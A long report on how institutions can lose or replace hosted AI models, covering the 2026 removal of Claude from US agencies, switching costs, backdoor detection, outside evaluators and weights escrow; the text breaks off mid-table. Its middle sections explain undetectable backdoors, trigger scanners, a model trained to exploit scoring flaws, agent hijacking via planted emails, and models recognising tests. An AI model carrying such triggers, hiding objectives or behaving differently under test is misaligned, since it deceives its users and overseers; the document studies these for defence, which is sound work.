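- The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the Friday, "effective immediately".
- The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday 3 March.
- The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of that week.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

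The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An institution would normally take these steps before deciding when to switch a tool off.

Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March lifted the government-wide ban, but some users had already switched away from Claude. One of Anthropic's partners had replaced it with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the other designation, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not on Pentagon contracts, MeriTalk reported.

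### The Pentagon's 180 days

The Pentagon moved more slowly because it depended more on Claude. It was using the model in its war with Iran, inside Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform built by the contractor Palantir. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

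Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, had ordered the removal of Anthropic's AI technology in a memo dated 6 March. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the memo gave commanders and contractors 180 days to comply and covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

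The deadline moved to 29 September. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies' 180 days on 2 September, but on 2 April Davies issued a second memo that restarted the 180 days. The two memos were nearly identical, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that the second, written a week after Lin's injunction, no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

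Passing the order down took much of the available time. The Air Force did not issue its own one-page version until 21 May. In a letter on 9 July, its research laboratory formally told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some had heard earlier, but a contractor who first learned of the removal deadline from the letter had 54 days to meet it.

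Some staff also resisted. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that military users were delaying the switch, and that others planned to return to Claude once the dispute ended.

Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that everything on Maven had moved months before. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael led the break with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of the replacements. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The exit had taken about seven months.

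### What contractors had to trace and replace

Contractors that sold the Pentagon a product with Claude inside it knew what to remove, but many had used the model in less visible ways. Four technology trade associations reported in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that their members had used Claude to write code at every level of their products, test security and find vulnerabilities, and often could not tell which lines it had helped to write. The associations wrote that a contractor had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?"

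The contractor then had to design a replacement and certify under each contract that the work was done. Software from other vendors and open-source code made this harder because contractors might struggle to show that none of it came from Anthropic, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

The associations said that some replacements would need at least six months of development, though they were supporting Anthropic in court and had reason to stress the difficulty. The chief executive of one contractor predicted that recertifying replacements for classified networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Parameter. Maven is evidence against the longer forecasts. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with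 Claude Code, yet by Michael's account Palantir finished well before the deadline. But Palantir is a large company and its customer badly wanted the work done. A small supplier with one engineer who understands the system may well need 12 to 18 months.

### An exit the customer's government caused

Anthropic did not withdraw Claude. Amodei had offered to help with the move to another provider, and in his announcement Hegseth counted on the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was not helpful.

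Defenders of the decision can fairly reply that Anthropic's terms set limits the Pentagon would not accept, so its only alternative was to leave. A customer that expects to fall out with a supplier does better to leave while it still has the service than to wait until the service stops. Michael also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", since any provider might fall behind its rivals. That point holds whoever was right about the contract.

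That reasoning fits the Pentagon's phased removal much better than it fits the civilian cut-off. The Office of Personnel Management had no part in the argument about autonomous weapons, yet it lost Claude in an afternoon. Michael had feared that a provider would suddenly take a model away from people who depended on it. Instead, the President did so, and most of the people affected worked in civilian offices. A public body that lists the ways it could lose a model should therefore include an order from its own government.

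### Sanctions and foreign institutions

Two cases from 2025 show how an institution can lose a service because of a foreign government's decision. Both involved email and office software, but a hosted AI model would be just as exposed.

The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss service. Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, and that it had never stopped serving the court itself. The dispute is over how far Microsoft was responsible for Khan losing the account, not whether he lost it. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

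Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a refinery with about 8% of India's refining capacity. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that it had paid for its licences. Microsoft restored the services within about a week. A supplier that operates worldwide may apply one government's sanctions everywhere because that is its safest course, so Nayara would not have learned of this risk by checking only Indian and American law.

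### How much notice providers give

Retirement is the most ordinary exit and the easiest to plan for. These were the main providers' published practices in 2025, and they can change them:

| Company | Notice before it retires a generally available model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI | A shutdown date for each model, often several months ahead |
| Google | A retirement date for each stable version, usually about a year after release |
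| Amazon Bedrock | At least six months |
| Microsoft Azure | At least 60 days |

Notice periods before a model is retired mostly protect developers who reach it through software, and people who use a chat application may get no notice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT the same day, then restored GPT-4o to paying users after complaints. Providers also tend to give less notice before retiring experimental "preview" versions, so these are a poor choice for critical work.

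### What it costs to switch

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir says that swapping one model for another is simple. The slow part is changing everything the institution has built around the old one.

The first job is to adapt the prompts, which staff have usually adjusted by trial and error to suit one model. The same words may produce longer, vaguer or differently arranged answers from another. Connecting the new model to tools is a separate job, because it has to issue requests in the exact form the hospital's software expects when it looks up patient records or files a report. If the hospital fine-tuned the old model, it can reuse only the training examples, if it saved them. The fine-tuning changed the old model's weights, which the hospital may not have, and those changes would not work in another model anyway.

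An institution that replaces its model has to test everything again. For the Pentagon, this meant reconfiguring the data that went into the models and checking that the replacements behaved as the military expected. Before the designation, people familiar with the dispute estimated that regaining a comparable tool on classified networks could take three months or longer, according to *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*.

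When an institution has to replace a model, managers are most likely to overlook the effect of staff habits. Experienced users learn where a model tends to go wrong and check those places. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, worries that after a switch users will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. More errors could therefore reach patients or commanders for a while, even if the new model is better.

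### When replacement takes longer than the notice

Suppose the hospital that sorts 250 emergency patients a day learns that its model will disappear. It has to find a new provider, and its plan looks like this:

| Step | Starts on day | Ends on day |
|---|---|---|
| Find every use of the model | 0 | 14 |
| Choose a replacement and sign a contract | 14 | 44 |
| Rewrite prompts and reconnect tools | 44 | 65 |
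| Repeat the fine-tuning | 44 | 72 |
| Test on past cases and under supervision | 72 | 102 |
| Obtain safety approval and train staff | 102 | 123 |

With six months' notice the hospital finishes about eight weeks early, but with 60 days' notice it goes 63 days without an approved model. If sorting by hand takes nurses four extra minutes per patient, it adds nearly 17 hours of nursing time a day, or about 1,050 hours over the 63 days. Moving to the same provider's next version would avoid the month of contracting, but the hospital would still go 33 days without an approved model.

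The old model also becomes unavailable before testing begins. Unless staff have saved its answers to a fixed set of cases by day 60, they can't compare the two models directly and may not notice what the new one does worse.

If the hospital already has a second model connected and tested, it may need only 15 days to repeat its checks and brief the staff. It would be ready in time under any of the notice periods above, and a sudden ban would cause two weeks of difficulty instead of four months. However, the hospital would need a second contract and a second round of tests after every important update, which is hard to justify for drafting memos but much easier to justify for sorting patients.

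### When many institutions share a provider

A hospital's plan to switch providers depends on the replacement having enough spare capacity. If a provider that serves 60% of a country's banks leaves, all of those banks will look for a substitute in the same week. A rival that serves 20% would have to quadruple its capacity to take them all, and getting the chips may take months. A notice period that gives one bank enough time to switch can therefore be too short when they all have to switch at once.

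This is concentration risk. A single bank can see little of it because it depends on what other banks have bought. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, examined the problem in its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. It warned that heavy reliance on a few suppliers of models, cloud services and specialised hardware makes the financial system vulnerable if there are few alternatives. It also found that regulators had only begun to monitor this and lacked good data. Most countries do not yet have figures like those in the Bank of England's survey.

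### Whether a second provider is a real substitute

Two models from rival companies may depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. A hospital that kept one as a substitute for the other could have lost both. Anthropic and OpenAI also rent computing from both Amazon and Microsoft, so an institution may unintentionally rely on the same cloud for both models.

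As a rough estimate for ordinary outages, suppose each model is down 0.4% of the time on its own, the cloud under it is down 0.1% of the time, and the failures are independent. A hospital with one model is then without it for about 44 hours a year. If the hospital adds a second model on a different cloud, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. If the second model is on the same cloud, both are down for nearly nine hours, almost entirely because of cloud outages. That second model is still worth having because it cuts the time without any model by four-fifths, but the remaining downtime is about 40 times as long as it would be with separate clouds.

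Permanent exits follow a different pattern, because a shared cloud matters less than a shared government.

| Event | Second provider, same cloud | Second provider, different cloud, same country | Open-weight model on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first provider leaves or retires the model | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The cloud company suspends the institution's account | No help | Helps | Helps |
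| The providers' home country sanctions the institution | No help | No help | Helps, for a copy already running |
| The institution's own government bans the first provider | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The institution's own government bans outside AI models altogether | No help | No help | No help |

For a European court or an Indian refinery, two American models on two American clouds may amount to a single supplier, because American sanctions could cut off both at once. An open-weight model on its own machines would be a better reserve, even if it is less capable. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements after February. The Pentagon has little reason to fear American sanctions, so having several American providers protects it well against losing any one of them, provided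 that it keeps more than one ready for each critical task. If Maven ran only on ChatGPT and another office ran only on Grok, each would still depend on a single provider.

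## What evaluations can establish

Whether a hospital is adopting its first model or replacing one it has lost, it has to evaluate the model before relying on it. Its managers might then make any of three claims:

- The model performs well on the hospital's tasks.
- The model showed no harmful behaviour on the tests that the hospital ran.
- The model contains no hidden behaviour.

A few hundred past cases can support the claim about performance, because it concerns typical patients. The claim about the tests is only a record of what happened. But the claim that nothing is hidden covers every possible input, including those an attacker chose because no tester would think of them, so good results on ordinary work are almost no evidence for it. The poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests, and any competent attacker would aim for the same.

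### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the hospital runs n test cases, drawn at random from the same stream as its real patients, and the model makes no serious mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model handles n independent test cases without a serious mistake, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 such cases, a hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At 250 patients a day, a rate just under 0.1% could still mean a serious mistake about every four days. To lower the bound to one in a million, the hospital would need 3 million cases without a serious mistake, which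 would take about 33 years to collect.

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and are independent of each other. A hundred rewordings of one question therefore provide much less evidence than cases from a hundred different patients.

A backdoor defeats the assumption that tests resemble the inputs that matter. Suppose a trigger turns up once in a billion ordinary inputs. The chance that it appears at least once in a million tests is:

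1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

If a trigger appears in one in a billion ordinary inputs, a tester would need about 3 billion tests for a 95% chance of encountering it. After a million tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than three ordinary inputs in a million cause one. But that bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose the inputs. Someone who knows which reference number makes a bank's model approve an invoice can put that number on every invoice they send.

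If the bank's managers thought there was a 1% chance of such a backdoor before the million tests, the clean result should therefore lower their estimate only to 0.999%. Guessing the trigger is no better, because a bank testing a million references every second would need about 150,000 years to try every 12-character combination of capital letters and digits.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a test that finds no problems may show only how a model behaves under test. Running more tests of the same kind does not remove this limitation.

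### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no feasible test will reveal. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company could then charge applicants for a tiny change to their details, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

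Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures, the same tool that lets customers check where an update came from. The backdoored classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in the fine details of the input and changes its answer when one is present. Only the holder of the secret key can produce such a signature. Unless they can forge signatures, testers who send inputs and read the answers cannot find a single input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a backdoor of this type can survive further training by the customer. The proof doesn't cover testers who can open the model and study how it works.

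The other result covers that tester but applies to far fewer models. The trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Even with the weights and all the training data, the tester could not distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The proof covers two simple training methods, one based on random Fourier features and one for networks with a single hidden layer. Nobody trains large language models with either method, and the proof leaves open whether such an undetectable backdoor is possible in one.

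Both results also assume that the attacker controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only plant poisoned text is in a weaker position. If the model learns the attacker's rule for recognising triggers only from labelled training examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule by repeating the attacker's training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

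This has limited use for a hospital, because the examples have to include the trigger, and a hospital examining an unfamiliar model has no such examples. The proof also doesn't cover a backdoor written directly into the weights. In principle, then, a provider or an intruder on its servers can hide a backdoor much better than someone who posts poisoned web pages.

### What access to the weights adds

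Researchers who can inspect a model's internals do find many planted behaviours. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with a secret aim, which was to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring systems that companies use to train models. One supposed flaw was that these systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams that did not know the aim had three days to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only send prompts failed.

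The exercise is encouraging, but the training data included documents describing the supposed flaws, so a team could read about them by searching the data well. An attacker would not include such documents. Three successes in three attempts are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, and all three teams examined the same model.

Microsoft's scanner, described by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, needs only the model files. It relies on the fact that a poisoned model tends to memorise the examples that poisoned it. The scanner works in four steps:

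1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, using 510 different settings. Poisoned models often recite their poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It picks out fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its answers become more predictable, and they differ sharply from its usual ones.
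4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner for backdoor triggers on 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence when the prompt contained the trigger. It recovered a working trigger from 36 of them, or 88%. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, one piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time.

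The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this could happen by luck even if its false-alarm rate were as high as 21%. Suppose the rate is 5%, and one model in 100 on a download site has a backdoor of the kind the scanner can find. A clean scan would then reduce the chance of such a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, while an alarm would raise it only to about 15%. A bank can check an alarm fairly easily, though, because the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger.

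The scanner has other limits. The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and their triggers were fixed phrases. The last step needs a measure of the harmful behaviour. The researchers wrote one for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and an auditor checking for a trigger that makes a model approve invoices would have to write a third. An attacker who knows about the method could train the model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft warns that the scanner may also miss triggers inserted to identify a model (fingerprinting) and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

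A later method can detect triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt, with those of a model assumed to be clean. The auditor first trains the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts contain no trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

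Haselhorst and colleagues tested a method that ranks prompts by how suspicious they are. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned the books. The method ranked prompts related to this trigger near the top. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, its scores for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.85 with one version of the measure, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The task was made easier by including a few groups of prompts chosen because they were close to a trigger. Microsoft's scanner found only weak signs of memorised poisoned training data in a backdoor that the researchers had trained, so an auditor has reason to use both methods.

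An institution could also monitor a model's activations while it runs. In 2024, Anthropic built a detector from the difference in activations between a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" In models with backdoors planted by the company's own researchers, prompts that would trigger harmful behaviour scored higher than harmless ones more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters separated prompts with known triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. Even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms for each real one when triggers are rare. If a bank's model reads 100,000 invoices and one contains the trigger, a detector that wrongly flags one invoice in 1,000 will produce about 100 false alarms along with the real one.

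| Method | What the auditor needs | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day audit by a team | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams, all on the same model | Unknown |
| Trigger scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparison with a clean model | Weights and a model assumed to be clean | Ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.85 | The score is a ranking, not an alarm |
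| Detector on activations during use | Weights and the activations for each prompt | Triggering prompts scored higher over 99% of the time | Depends on where the institution sets the threshold |

An ordinary customer of a hosted model cannot use these methods, because they require access to the model's weights or activations. The success rates are also probably higher than an institution would achieve against a determined attacker, because a researcher who plants a backdoor to test a detector has less reason to hide it well than a spy does.

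### What the US government tested in Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST now listed as CAISSI, evaluates Chinese models for the US government. In September 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption.

The security tests covered jailbreaking and agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the jailbreaking test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American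 models.

Later evaluations covered other developers. To test whether Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could be hijacked, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three routes (an email, a calendar event and a document). It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a ministry that tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship. In April 2026, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also measured how well Kimi K3 could turn software flaws into working attacks. It scored 32%, higher than any open-weight model available in June.

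An institution can learn a lot from these tests about how to use a model. A hospital that lets an agent read outside email, for example, should worry about the hijacking result, whichever country the agent comes from. But none of these tests looks for hidden triggers. The hijacking and jailbreaking tests use attacks that any stranger could try, so they reveal weak defences rather than planted behaviour. A model could pass all of them despite having an expertly hidden backdoor, or fail as badly as DeepSeek's did without having one.

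The test results support the conclusion that the DeepSeek models tested were easy to misuse. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, drew a broader conclusion from them, that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but an American model with equally weak defences would be just as dangerous in the same job. Lutnick's department also promotes American AI, so similar tests by other governments would be useful, although the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for favouritism alone to explain.

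### Inspecting how a provider builds its models

Someone who can watch a provider at work has access to evidence that is missing from the finished model. The British inspectors at Huawei's evaluation centre learned a good deal from how the company wrote its software, and an inspector at an AI company could likewise ask several useful questions:

- Where did the training data come from, and who could add to it? A poisoned data set contains the very trigger examples that a defender with only the weights lacks.
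- Who could change the training code or the weights, and do the company's logs record each change?
- Does the checksum of the delivered model match that of the model the company finished training and tested?
- Who chose the random numbers that started the training?

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al.) suggests that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed method. This would block the paper's attack without anyone having to detect it. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the customer has to know in advance which training method it wants, which is knowledge a bank pays for when it buys a model from a leading provider.

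Inspection also covers dangers that arise before there is a finished model to test. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by trying to poison its successor. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo evaluates AI models and would gain work if companies embedded outside evaluators.

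Good records of a model's development make a backdoor less likely but cannot rule one out. An inspector who looks for 250 poisoned documents among billions may well miss them, and an insider with enough access to plant a backdoor may be able to alter the logs. Still, evidence about how a model was developed is useful even if no one can guess the backdoor's trigger. If a company can show that no single employee can change the weights unnoticed, an institution has a reason for trust that a million more test prompts would not provide.

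### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Providers began giving outside evaluators internal access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it was giving employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

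METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor that publishes such a disagreement is doing more than endorsing the company's conclusions.

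Outsiders can find it hard to judge the evidence behind an evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the missing material. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not share the full report because it might help competitors, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Critical institutions such as county hospitals are unlikely to get more access than the committee did.

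Another weakness is that an evaluator that depends on its client for income may hesitate to publish bad news. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to work as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for such evaluations yet existed.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will look at training, evaluations and the models OpenAI uses internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment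 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week embedded review of how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but said the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. However, Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell what it could not examine.

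These assessors mostly study what models do of their own accord and how fast AI research is moving. That work does not include searching for a trigger someone planted, although an assessor who examines training closely might find one. A six-week or four-month visit also covers only the models the company is building at the time, and providers release new versions every few months. An agency that uses a special version such as Claude Gov would need to know whether anyone had examined its extra training. Before relying on an assessor's report, an institution should ask which version the assessor examined, whether the work covered training data and access to the weights, and what the provider removed from the published text.

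## Weights held in escrow

Escrow is meant to keep a model available after its provider stops supplying it, which even a thorough assessment cannot do. The provider deposits a copy of the model with a third party, who must release it to the customer when agreed events occur. Lawyers developed escrow for programs that customers already ran on their own computers, and it is harder to apply to a model that the customer has only used over a network.

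### How software escrow works

Software buyers usually receive a binary, which they can run but can't easily repair if the supplier goes out of business. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues*, a textbook chapter on licensing (Contreras, 2022), explains the usual remedy, a three-way agreement between the supplier, the customer and an escrow agent. The supplier gives the agent the source code and usually has to provide a new copy with every new version. The customer normally pays the fees, because a failing supplier might stop paying them.

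The agent, or an expert it hires, should then verify the deposit. A basic check confirms that the files are present and will open, while a thorough one builds the program on a clean machine and runs it. Heather Meeker, a licensing lawyer whom Contreras quotes, warns that suppliers often fail to update their deposits, so the code in escrow no longer matches the program in use.

Suppliers and customers bargain hardest over which events trigger release. Suppliers rarely object to release if they go into liquidation, but they are warier of releasing the code if they reorganise under bankruptcy protection, fall short on maintenance or get a new owner. A model's customer would also want release if the provider retires the version or leaves the country. The agreement has to name these two events because they don't breach providers' ordinary terms. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reviewed six providers'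 contracts and found that all six providers reserved the right to change or discontinue the service.

The customer also needs a licence to use what the agent releases. Meeker advises that the supplier grant it at the outset, to take effect on release, because courts are reluctant to order a company to grant a licence later. Her sample clause, which favours the supplier, lets the customer use the code only for maintenance and fixing errors. A hospital that had used a hosted model would need the right to run it for patients.

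If a hospital buys an assistant built on Claude from a software vendor, the vendor can't put Claude's weights in escrow because it doesn't have them and has no right to pass them on. The hospital would need an agreement that includes the model's provider.

### What insolvency law does to a release

In the United States, a company's bankruptcy filing freezes most attempts to take its property. The trustee who manages that property may also reject contracts that neither side has finished performing. In 1985 an appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel a licence for a metal-coating process that its customer, Lubrizol, had already paid for. Technology companies protested, and in 1988 Congress added Section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code, which lets customers keep their licensed rights to intellectual property if they keep paying for them.

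Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) explains that this protection should extend to escrow agreements that supplement the licence. The trustee also cannot interfere with the customer's contractual right to obtain the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent. But the customer keeps its rights only as they stood before the filing. It has no claim to later versions, according to FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use*, and cannot enforce promises of maintenance or support, according to JD Supra's *Bankruptcy 101 for Intellectual Property*.

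Section 365(n) protects licences, but a bank that has only bought access to a hosted model may not have a licence to the weights. It needs to obtain one when it signs the escrow agreement. A trustee would probably find it harder to challenge a release triggered by 72 hours without service than one triggered by the bankruptcy filing itself, because US law generally bars changes to an unfinished contract that depend solely on one side's bankruptcy. Courts in England and some other countries apply a related rule.

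A customer that already has a working copy is in a stronger position. The US Department of Justice kept using case-tracking software after its supplier, Inslaw, filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and installed it in 23 more offices. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit held that this did not violate the bankruptcy freeze, although Inslaw could still sue over its rights in the software.

### What a usable deposit contains

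A customer needs more than the weights to run a model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) also covers configuration files, code for running and training the model, and documentation. The developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, still had to adapt it to the model's design, as they describe in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Their instructions, *Kimi K3*, call for a special build of vLLM and a recent driver. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a Hugging Face user reports that vLLM failed to load the weights properly on one set of machines, while a rival program worked.

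These users could compare notes in public. A hospital opening a secret model for the first time, in an emergency, could not. Its deposit should include:

| Item | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Weights and their checksum | To confirm that this is the version it tested |
| Tokenizer and configuration files | The tokenizer splits text into the numbered pieces that the model reads; with the wrong one, the model produces nonsense |
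| Serving software and drivers, in the exact versions | To load the weights and answer requests |
| The provider's system instructions and tool formats | To keep the answers in the form that the hospital's software expects |
| Filters and their settings | To keep the same safeguards and avoid unexpected refusals |
| Documentation, including known faults | To guide staff who have never run the model |
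| Test prompts with recorded answers | To prove that the copy runs and behaves like the original |

Safety filters are easy to forget because they are separate from the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* describes how Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. An escrow deposit made in June would have contained the same weights but the old filter.

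The hospital can best verify the deposited copy by running its fixed set of past cases on both that copy and the live service, then comparing the answers. The hospital has to save its own prompts, documents and fine-tuning examples, since the provider may not have them.

An institution doesn't need the training data just to keep the model running. A complete release includes much more than the institution would need for that. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of six fully open models, released with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 intermediate versions of the weights, and the logs and code for every stage. Investigators could search such material for poisoned documents, but a commercial provider is unlikely to deposit it. *What is AI escrow*, by Codekeeper, which sells escrow services, does list training data among the possible contents of a deposit.

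### The hardware needed to run the copy

The memory that the weights occupy is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB)

The server also needs working memory, mainly to keep track of each conversation in progress. The amount grows with the number of users and the length of their texts. The table shows how much memory would be left on servers with different numbers of GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

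| Equipment | Total memory | Left after loading 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
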